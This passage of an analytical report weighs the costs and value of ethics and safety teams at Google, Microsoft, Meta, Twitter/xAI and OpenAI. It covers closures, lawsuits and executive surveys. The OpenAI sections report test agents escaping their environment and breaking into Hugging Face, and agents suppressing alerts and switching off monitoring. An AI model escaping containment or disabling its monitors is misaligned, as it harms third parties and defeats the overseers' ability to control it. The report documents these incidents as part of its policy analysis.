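The dismissals made Gebru and Bender's paper famous. A sceptical executive could conclude that Google would have been better off without ethics researchers, since it would have had no Gebru to dismiss. But Bender worked at a university and could have published much the same criticism without any co-authors from Google, although few people outside the field would have read it.

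Two comparisons suggest that Google's handling of Gebru's team did more harm than having the team. Twitter published its own researchers' criticism of its image cropping a few months later and got mostly favourable coverage. The Google committee that gave up the credit-scoring contract cost the company business without causing a public row. That committee could settle disagreements by vote, whereas Gebru's group had expertise and a public reputation but no agreed way to challenge a decision. Its members' only real leverage was to threaten to leave or to speak publicly.

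Both comparisons are loose. Twitter's findings were milder, and the company had already decided to change the product. The cloud committee was judging someone else's project rather than defending its own work. Gebru and Google had also been in conflict over diversity for some time, so a better review procedure might only have delayed her departure.

There is almost no evidence of how much Google benefited from its ethics teams. The Ethical AI group developed model cards, which other companies adopted, but nobody has estimated how many faults they helped Google to catch. Responsible Innovation's reviewers may have prevented several scandals between 2018 and 2024, or none. To find out, an outsider would need the team's recommendations, the decisions that followed and a record of how the products performed. Google has all three for Bard, the only launch that reviewers are publicly known to have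 opposed.

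## Microsoft, Meta and Twitter: teams closed or spread across product groups

Google kept most of its ethics staff but moved them from one manager to another. Microsoft, Meta and Twitter closed central teams between September 2022 and November 2023, although Microsoft and Meta found other jobs for many of the staff. Too much else changed in this period for outsiders to judge the teams' value by comparing each company's record before and after the closure. All three companies laid off thousands of employees, and Microsoft and Meta were starting to release generative AI, which fails in ways their older products did not.

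### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the team helped designers apply them. For example, it created a role-playing game in which designers thought through the harm a product might do.

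In October 2022, Microsoft transferred most of the team to other parts of the company, leaving about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, explained the decision in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He told staff that the team was not going away and that more of its work would happen inside product teams. On 6 March 2023, while Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people, he told the remaining staff that the company was closing the team.

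In its defence, Microsoft said it had spent six years adding people to its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI to put its principles into practice. Its own figures support this. In May 2023 Brad Smith, the company's president, said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. A year later Microsoft reported more than 400, over half of them full time. The number of full-time staff grew by at least 70 in the year after the company closed a team of seven. Some of these people may have gained a new job title while doing the same work, but the figures make it unlikely that Microsoft was giving up on AI ethics.

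Microsoft lost a central group that turned general principles into design decisions. One former employee said that people would read the Office of Responsible AI's principles and not know how they applied. Specialists inside product teams could do the same job, perhaps better, but they would answer to managers who had just been told to launch quickly.

Those managers had a strong financial reason to hurry. Microsoft told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. If each of the original team's 30 members cost $400,000 a year, which is only a guess, the whole team cost $12 million a year. A delay that lost Microsoft a hundredth of a percentage point for a year would have cost $20 million. Bing gained less than one percentage point worldwide in 2023, according to the web analytics firm StatCounter, so hurrying brought in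 less money than executives had hoped. But even half a point would have been worth $1 billion a year by Microsoft's estimate.

### The warning about the image generator

In 2022, the team tested Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. Its researchers found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. They warned in a memo that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand. They suggested blocking living artists' names and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for their name. They also objected to OpenAI's terms, which gave users full ownership of the images.

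Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither suggestion before launching the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both may be true, because Microsoft could have made other changes.

The warning has proved fairly accurate. In February 2023, Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes a rival image generator, for using more than 12 million of its pictures in training. That September, OpenAI announced that the next version of DALL-E would decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, which is close to what the team had suggested. But it is not clear that ignoring the advice harmed Microsoft, since Getty sued a different company and Bing switched to the new version of DALL-E within weeks of the announcement.

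Microsoft's wider record is also hard to interpret. In February 2023, when the ethics team was down to about seven people, the company released a Bing chatbot that insulted users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. In January 2024, after the team had closed, reporters traced fake sexual images of Taylor Swift to people using Microsoft's Designer software. But the company's worst chatbot scandal came in March 2016, before it had an ethics committee, when users got its Tay chatbot to post racist messages within a day of its launch. The team never had to review a product like the Bing chatbot when it had 30 people, so nobody can say whether the larger team would have done better.

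### Microsoft's current structure

In its 2026 responsible AI report, Microsoft describes a system with several levels:

- A Responsible AI Council, made up of corporate vice-presidents from every area of the business, supports quarterly oversight meetings. Brad Smith and Kevin Scott lead it together.
- Selected leaders in each division put changes in policy into practice.
- Responsible AI "champions" inside the product groups give advice and help with daily work.
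- A committee of the board of directors hears regularly from the company's responsible AI leaders.

The Office of Responsible AI still reviews sensitive products. In 2025, it also began advising on new capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as agents that can operate a computer. A central red team carried out more than 100 operations that year. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the company's Responsible AI Standard. Policy, engineering and research staff now maintain guidance that turns the standard's requirements into instructions for engineers, which is roughly the job the closed team used to do.

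Microsoft says on its AI governance page that no one team is solely responsible for adopting responsible AI practices. But the company has kept its central policy, testing and review staff, and added specialists inside product groups. This is close to the mixed arrangement favoured in the interview studies.

As chief technology officer, Scott brings to the council the power to make product teams follow a decision, which a team of philosophers and designers lacked. But Montgomery said the old team was broken up because Scott and another executive demanded speed. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, so the champions can use it to object to their own manager's decisions, though this takes some courage.

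### Meta's two teams

Meta's Responsible Innovation team had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and other staff who looked for possible harm in new products. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team. Meta said that most of the team's members would continue similar work elsewhere, but did not guarantee them new jobs.

Meta had a separate Responsible AI team that worked on problems in its models, such as bias. Business Insider reported that layoffs earlier in 2023 had left it "a shell of a team". That November, The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team, moving most of its staff to the generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

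The Responsible AI team's influence had been limited well before this. In 2021, Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that Facebook's leaders had directed the team towards bias in algorithms and away from how recommendations might spread misinformation and political extremism. Because other teams handled misinformation, the Responsible AI team could have done little about some of the company's most damaging controversies, even if its work on bias had been very good.

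Meta had embarrassing incidents both before and after it broke up the team. In September 2021, when the team was two years old, Facebook's software asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to see more "videos about Primates". The company apologised and switched the feature off. In August 2025, nearly two years after the breakup, Reuters reported that Meta's written standards allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called the passages mistakes and removed them. According to the document, the company's chief ethicist had approved the standards, along with legal, policy and engineering staff.

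### Automating most risk reviews

In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, according to internal documents. Until then, human reviewers had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The documents showed that Meta was considering automating even reviews of sensitive subjects such as AI safety and risks to young people.

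Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. Zvika Krieger, a former director of Responsible Innovation, told NPR that most product managers are not experts in this work and are not evaluated on it. He added that such self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

Automation doesn't have to make reviews worse. Suppose Meta has 1,000 launches, 20 of them dangerous, and its hurried reviewers catch half of those 20. Now suppose the questionnaire clears 900 launches and sends the other 100, including 15 dangerous ones, to the reviewers. With ten times as long to spend on each launch, they might catch 80% of the 15, or twelve. But if Meta dismisses most of the reviewers and the rest are as hurried as before, they will catch only seven or eight.

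At least some of the benefit Meta got from automating reviews seems to have been a smaller staff. In October 2025, it laid off employees in its risk organisation because more automated reviews meant it needed fewer roles in some areas, according to a memo published by Business Insider. There are no public figures on how many dangerous launches Meta's reviewers caught before or after.

### Meta's research in court

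Meta's internal research has become evidence in lawsuits over harm to young users. In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial against Meta in Oakland on behalf of a coalition of 29 states, accusing it of designing its platforms to keep children hooked and then hiding the harm. According to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, they showed the court a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". They also produced a 2021 survey of users aged 13 to 15, in which 27% said they had witnessed bullying on the platform within a single week, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances and 8.4% had seen content about self-harm.

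The states' first witness was Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned as a consultant on wellbeing at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He had written to Meta's chief product officer that young people "were experiencing harm at extraordinarily high rates", and that the company's published measures did not reflect this. Béjar had already testified in two other trials. The New Mexico trial ended in $942 million of damages, and the jury in the Los Angeles trial found Meta and YouTube liable.

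In Oakland, Béjar also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not told the truth when he publicly denied putting profits over safety, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Meta's lawyer told the court that the company had tried to address the risks to teenagers and had not deceived anyone about them.

The states argued, in part, that Meta had misled the public. In such a case, an internal warning is more damaging if executives have publicly said the opposite, so a company can partly protect itself by keeping its public statements consistent with its research. Research can also help the defence. Both sides in Oakland used the same survey, in which one in five teenagers felt worse after using the apps and 41% felt positive.

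In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court examined four documents in which Meta researchers discussed legal advice they had received between November 2022 and July 2023. She wrote in her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work on harm to teenagers, to limit the company's liability. Conversations with lawyers are normally confidential, but not if the client uses the advice to commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had done so and ordered it to hand over the documents. She did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm,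 judge rules*.

Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and ruled for Meta. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported the first decision, by a federal judge. Both rulings appear in the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, two business groups, filed in support of Meta. The federal judge found that Meta had not destroyed evidence, because it had kept the versions of the research from before and after the advice. The other court held that lawyers may advise on the direction of future research and on whether to publish it, as long as the company does not destroy or conceal evidence. In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's order stand because it found no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

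The courts disagreed about whether the lawyers' advice was confidential, but plaintiffs could use the research either way. In Washington, the advice also became evidence against Meta. Companies have legitimate reasons to ask lawyers to check research. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice point out that a careless sentence can make one employee's speculation look like the company's conclusion. But a lawyer who tells researchers to drop an unwelcome finding makes it less likely that executives will hear about the problem.

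### What the $17 billion settlement covers

The Oakland trial ended in its second week. On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories without admitting wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the settlement resolves the states' claims that Instagram and Facebook encouraged compulsive use by children and teenagers, that Meta illegally collected data from children under 13, and that it misled the public about the risks.

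Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion more if other large platforms adopt comparable protections, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The federal judge approved the deal the same day, although she had concerns about how Meta was handling confidential legal advice, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), so plaintiffs may use the research again.

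The settlement did not result from Meta closing its ethics teams. The email and the survey date from 2016 and 2021, before either team closed, and the states sued in October 2023, a month before Meta broke up the Responsible AI team. Béjar worked on wellbeing and belonged to neither team. The case is still relevant because it shows how much an ignored warning from any department can contribute to a lawsuit.

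It also shows how large the potential savings are. If two dozen ethics staff cost $500,000 each a year, Meta could employ them for $12 million, about 0.1 per cent of the minimum payment. They would be worth hiring even if they reduced the expected loss only slightly. But Meta's managers would have had to accept advice that reduced the time teenagers spent on Instagram. Two dozen advisers were unlikely to persuade them, because the company's stated goal was to increase that time.

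The settlement requires Meta to bring in an independent auditor with more power than most ethics teams have. The auditor gets wide access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Meta must also limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default, and only a parent can lift the limit.

### Twitter's ethics team

On 4 November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company began dismissing about half of its 7,500 employees. Those dismissed included all but one member of the machine-learning ethics team, whose study of image cropping had earned Twitter some credit the year before. Unlike Microsoft and Meta, Twitter did not say that other staff would take over the team's work.

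Twitter's finances and reputation then got much worse. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million over its paid blue ticks, its advertising records and its refusal to give researchers access to data. But advertisers had left for many reasons, including fake accounts with paid ticks, cuts to content moderation and Musk's own posts, none of which was the ethics team's responsibility. The most direct loss from the dismissals was the team's published research on bias in Twitter's algorithms.

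### Grok and safety staff at xAI

Musk founded an AI company, xAI, in 2023, and it bought X in March 2025. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found they could use xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which used a sample to estimate the number of sexualised images of children, so the true total could be higher or lower.

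X first restricted image generation to paying users, then said in mid-January 2026 that it had stopped Grok from making such pictures of real people. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot. The European Commission opened an investigation later that month, and an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December 2026.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had opened its own investigation on 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February, it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so the investigation covers only X (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints. It had found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their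 age, but X had fixed this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has not yet found that X broke the law.

xAI staff repeatedly warned Musk and others about inappropriate content from Grok, according to an unnamed source cited by KEYT, a Californian television station. Another source said that at a meeting a few weeks before the scandal, Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Around that time, three members of xAI's already small safety team, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

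Two former employees have described xAI in harsher terms. One told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever", a remark repeated by The Decoder. The other, an engineer named Devin Kim, is suing the company. He alleges that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

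Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources or from someone suing the company. The departures are also hard to interpret, because many others left xAI at the same time, some to start companies with money from its merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. But if the accounts are broadly right, employees saw the product and noticed the problem, and the person in charge disagreed with their advice and didn't follow it. More safety staff with the same authority would probably have made little difference.

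Twitter's ethics team, dismissed in 2022, had worked on cropping and ranking, and a different company, xAI, developed Grok. The team could have prevented the Grok scandal only if it had survived for three more years, gained a say over xAI's products and then persuaded Musk. His attitude to restrictions may explain both the dismissals and the scandal, in which case the first did not cause the second.

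Ofcom's investigation may provide better evidence. British law requires X to assess the risk of illegal content on its service, which an ethics or safety team could do, and the investigation still covers this duty. If Ofcom publishes what X's staff assessed before the scandal and how managers responded, outsiders will be able to tell whether the company missed the risk or chose to accept it.

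## OpenAI: specialist teams dissolved and the head of ethics not replaced

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dissolved three specialist teams between May 2024 and February 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved a fourth, Preparedness, but the company denies this. Its head of ethics left in July 2026, and OpenAI does not intend to have a single chief ethics officer again.

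Most of these were safety teams, but they faced much the same problem as ethics staff elsewhere. They advised a company that was moving quickly, and they depended on other people for computing power, information and time. Preparedness is the most similar to an ethics team, since it tested models before release and OpenAI might have to add safeguards because of the results.

| Team | Purpose | Size or promised resources | Formal power | Where the work went |
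|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment (2023–2024) | Find ways to control AI far more capable than people | 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | No known say over releases | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness (until October 2024) | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for such AI | Not public | Advice only | Chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams |
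| Mission Alignment (2024–2026) | Promote the company's mission | Seven people | No known say over releases | Other teams |
| Preparedness (from 2023; its end is disputed) | Test models for catastrophic risks and design safeguards | Not public | Results could trigger safeguards or a pause | Separate leads for each type of risk |

### Three teams without a say over releases

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the Superalignment team with the researcher Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research.

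Citing about six people who knew the team's work, Fortune reported that month that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that it never came close to getting its 20%. OpenAI had promised the computing power over four years and the team lasted ten months, so an even schedule would have given it only about a fifth of the total. But if Fortune's sources were right, managers also refused requests for much smaller amounts, which the schedule can't explain.

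John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as its developers intend. Three months later he left for Anthropic, a rival developer, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and that OpenAI's leaders had supported that work. His account is useful to compare with Leike's, although Schulman had not been running a team that was waiting for computing power it had been promised.

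Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed by this, and the company released most former employees from the agreements. The silence of people who left before then is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of OpenAI's safety work.

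Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for it, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He wanted more independence and fewer restrictions on what he could publish. His team's economists moved under OpenAI's chief economist, and he arranged for Mission Alignment to take on some of the team's other projects.

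OpenAI had created Mission Alignment only a month earlier, to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By February 2026 it had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI described this as a routine reorganisation. In July Achiam announced that he was leaving too. Kanchwala reports that he told colleagues there was no single reason, and that he now thought he could pursue the mission from outside a leading AI company.

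Any project that Brundage handed over therefore changed teams twice in sixteen months. The closures are still weak evidence about OpenAI's legal or financial risk. Nobody has shown that AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment ever changed a product, and Mission Alignment's purpose was so broad that its success would have been hard to judge. Superalignment's closure harmed OpenAI more, because two well-known researchers left and one of them publicly questioned the company's priorities.

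### The head of ethics

Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI in August 2025 after nearly six years at Meta, where she had been chief ethicist. She worked on how to develop models ethically, how people interact with AI, and the debate about machine consciousness. She left in July 2026 without a public announcement. Kanchwala gives no reason for her departure.

波波夫 thinks commercial pressure drove her out, and that she had no organisational support and little say in decisions. This is an outsider's inference. According to the essay, when she joined Meta in 2019 she asked to work among the engineers instead of in public relations, compliance or pure research. By 2021 she had led the development of checklists, test data and risk models that product teams had to use before launch. 波波夫 says ethics review became a formality after Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023. If so, working closely with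 engineers did not protect her influence once the team that supported her was gone.

According to the essay, OpenAI said it would no longer have a single chief ethics officer. There is a good case for spreading responsibility for ethics across its teams. One ethicist can't follow every product at a company of OpenAI's size, and engineers may stop thinking about harm if they believe that is the ethicist's job. A specialist in each team would also be closer to the engineers, as Microsoft argued when it closed its central ethics team.

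The argument against making everyone share the duty is that it becomes easy to neglect, especially when managers judge engineers on other work. Employees also need someone outside their team to go to when the team ignores a warning. A few weeks later, Google argued nearly the opposite of OpenAI's position when it moved its responsibility unit out of DeepMind to bring its safety staff closer together.

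OpenAI probably lost little capacity to review products when one person left, but it no longer has anyone whose whole job is to ask whether a product is ethical. Sharing that duty among staff would be a more convincing replacement if the company named the people responsible and said what they can require product teams to do.

### What happened to Preparedness

The Preparedness team had more influence over decisions because OpenAI had agreed in advance to act on certain results. Under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, the company tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An advisory group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to executives, who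 make the decisions.

This is weaker than a veto, but a manager must break a published rule to ignore a result. The board's safety committee can also delay a release. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters, in an article republished by LAist, that the committee needed more independence to work properly.

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in July 2026. According to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026), Johannes Heidecke, who led Safety Systems, left, and the company planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety. OpenAI said safety needed a more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Kanchwala does not report any stated disagreement over safety as a reason for Heidecke's exit. An executive in charge of both can stop a research project without persuading a colleague,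 but also has to answer for any delay.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had shut down Preparedness at the end of July. The company called the change streamlining, ahead of a planned public share sale. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and added the company's denial a day later. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

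Both sides agree that senior staff now handle separate subjects, so much of the dispute is about whether they still amount to a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Splitting the work by subject makes some sense, because testing a model's knowledge of viruses takes different skills from testing whether it can break into a computer. But some risks involve more than one subject. For example, an AI agent may be good at hacking and also prone to ignoring instructions. Someone has to consider those findings together, and this is presumably now Jain's job.

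### Assessments that still delayed a model

Risk assessments continued to affect OpenAI's decisions after the reported closure. On 7 August 2026, about a week later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the framework required the pause, and that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government of the delay.

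On 18 August, the company also confirmed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and said the new safeguards were good enough for release.

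The framework's part in this delay is less clear. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said in September that the two-week pause followed that break-in, and in August it gave both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause on Astra work is better evidence of the framework's influence, because Astra had no part in the break-in and OpenAI tied the decision to a test result.

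OpenAI wrote that the measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its expanded monitoring, in which AI systems check what other models do, uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. On that estimate, monitoring $100 million of computing would cost about $20 million, more than the salaries of most ethics teams. An AI developer may therefore spend much more on safeguards than on the staff who recommend them.

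This evidence suggests that OpenAI continued to assess severe risks after it reorganised Preparedness. But executives had strong reason to be careful a few weeks after a public break-in. A better test would be a Critical result in a year without such an incident, when a competitor was about to launch. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework, and the safety staff's influence will depend on whether the new version still requires the company to act on their results.

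### Whether the closures led to the break-in

The break-in came before the end of Preparedness, if the team did end, so its closure can't have caused the break-in. Chen reported Heidecke's departure on 11 July and OpenAI didn't disclose the break-in until 21 July, so the departure wasn't a response to the public outcry. The other three closures were early enough to have contributed. Superalignment's is the most plausible contributor, because that team worked on keeping AI under human control. But OpenAI had dissolved it more than two years earlier and continued alignment research elsewhere, and there is no evidence that the team would have secured this test environment.

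OpenAI's own account suggests a more direct explanation for the break-in. The company had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and did not cover all the training and testing in which models could use tools. It also believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in, but those safeguards were not in place for this test. A review just before launch would have come too late to prevent a break-in during testing.

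Preparedness still existed in July, so having a specialist team was not enough to prevent the incident. It is not public whether its staff had warned anyone about the test environment. If they had no say over how researchers ran such tests, their mandate was too narrow. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain level of ability. This requirement is similar to a compulsory launch review but applies much earlier.

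### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. No court has ruled on these allegations.

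*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the break-in. Even if a problem is common to the industry, a company may still be expected to have guarded against it, particularly if it had told the public that it was doing so.

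In one part of the case, Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people by publicly assuring them that it tested its models in secure conditions under constant supervision. The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and that claim does not depend on what the company said about safety.

The state is also using OpenAI's disclosures against it. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models become harder to supervise. The complaint also quotes a warning by current and former employees that people could permanently lose control of AI. OpenAI's omissions have caused it trouble too. It told investigators about more than 80 times it had lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's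 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If OpenAI had published them all, the state would have had more incidents to cite but a weaker argument that the company had hidden the problem.

The penalty is hard to estimate because it depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. One violation for each of 80 incidents would come to $400,000, perhaps the yearly cost of one specialist. If the court found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works. A court order restricting its tests could cost more than the fines, since two weeks without some of its training was already expensive.

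Other states have focused on harm to ChatGPT's users. Boone reports that at least eight had sued OpenAI before California did. In the first case, Florida accused the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings", according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If Florida can prove this, ignored warnings will have added to OpenAI's legal risk, as they did to Meta's. Dissolving a team would not remove that risk, because the company would still have its records and former employees could testify.

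OpenAI's written rules have also become a legal risk. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its framework required. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the claim and considered the framework's wording ambiguous. The law gives safety staff more leverage, because an executive who overrules them may now be breaking the law as well as company policy. It also gives the company a reason to write vaguer rules, which would lower its legal risk without making its models safer.

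## What executives report and how the public responds to ethics claims

Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are unusual companies. Surveys cover hundreds of firms in many industries, but the answers mostly reflect what managers believe about their own employer. The questions also tend to be about "responsible AI" or "AI governance", which can include software, training and written policies as well as staff, so a good result for a governance programme is only indirect evidence about ethics teams.

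### Reported losses and benefits

In the summer of 2025, the accounting and consulting firm EY ran an anonymous online survey of 975 senior executives in 21 countries (EY, 2025). All had some responsibility for AI and worked at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Almost all (99%) reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses of more than $1 million. EY estimated that affected companies lost an average of $4.4 million and called this estimate conservative.

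EY's announcement does not give the wording of the question or the period it covered, so it is unclear what executives counted as a loss. If companies lose $4.4 million every year, a $4 million ethics team like the imaginary company's would have to prevent 91% of the losses to pay for itself, while three specialists at $400,000 each would have to prevent 27%. Some of the losses may have been outside an ethics team's control. The most common problems were breaking AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%), and the sustainability setbacks may have more to do with electricity use than with harm to users.

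Companies that monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings. These are relative figures. Overall, 54% of executives reported better revenue growth, so if half the companies had monitoring, about 62% of those companies would have reported it, compared with 46% of the others. That gap is considerable, but a company can buy monitoring software without employing ethicists. EY also links oversight committees to better results but gives no separate figure for them.

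Another EY finding casts doubt on the executives' judgement. When EY asked them to choose the right controls for five AI risks, an average of 12% answered correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse. People who can't identify the right control are poorly placed to judge whether a control improved their company's results. The companies had adopted an average of seven out of nine responsible AI measures, yet nearly all reported losses. Either the measures did not prevent the losses or the companies adopted them afterwards, and a single survey can't show which.

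In *Responsible AI Management*, Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz of Ohio State University asked more directly what such programmes are worth. Between February and July 2023, with funding from Cisco, they surveyed American companies that used AI. The International Association of Privacy Professionals emailed the survey to 35,000 people and other groups also circulated it, but the researchers received only 75 usable replies. Respondents had to know about their company's programme and feel able to put a value on it, which probably excluded people whose programme had no noticeable effect.

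Everyone who rated their programme said it had at least some value, and almost 40% said "a lot" or "a great deal". That would be 19 people, since the published percentages fit 48 answers. They included all five respondents with a well-established programme. But about seven people who said their company's programme did not exist or had not yet been implemented also said they got some value from it. They may have been thinking of informal work or approving of the idea. Only 25% of companies measured their own performance on responsible AI, so most of the ratings must have been impressions.

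Respondents also rated six kinds of value. Product quality came first, with an average score of 2.90. Lower legal and regulatory risk came fourth, with 2.42, and better employee relations came last, with 1.64. The scale ran from no value to a great deal of value, so respondents couldn't report that a programme had made relations worse, and the survey can't show whether these programmes cause internal disputes.

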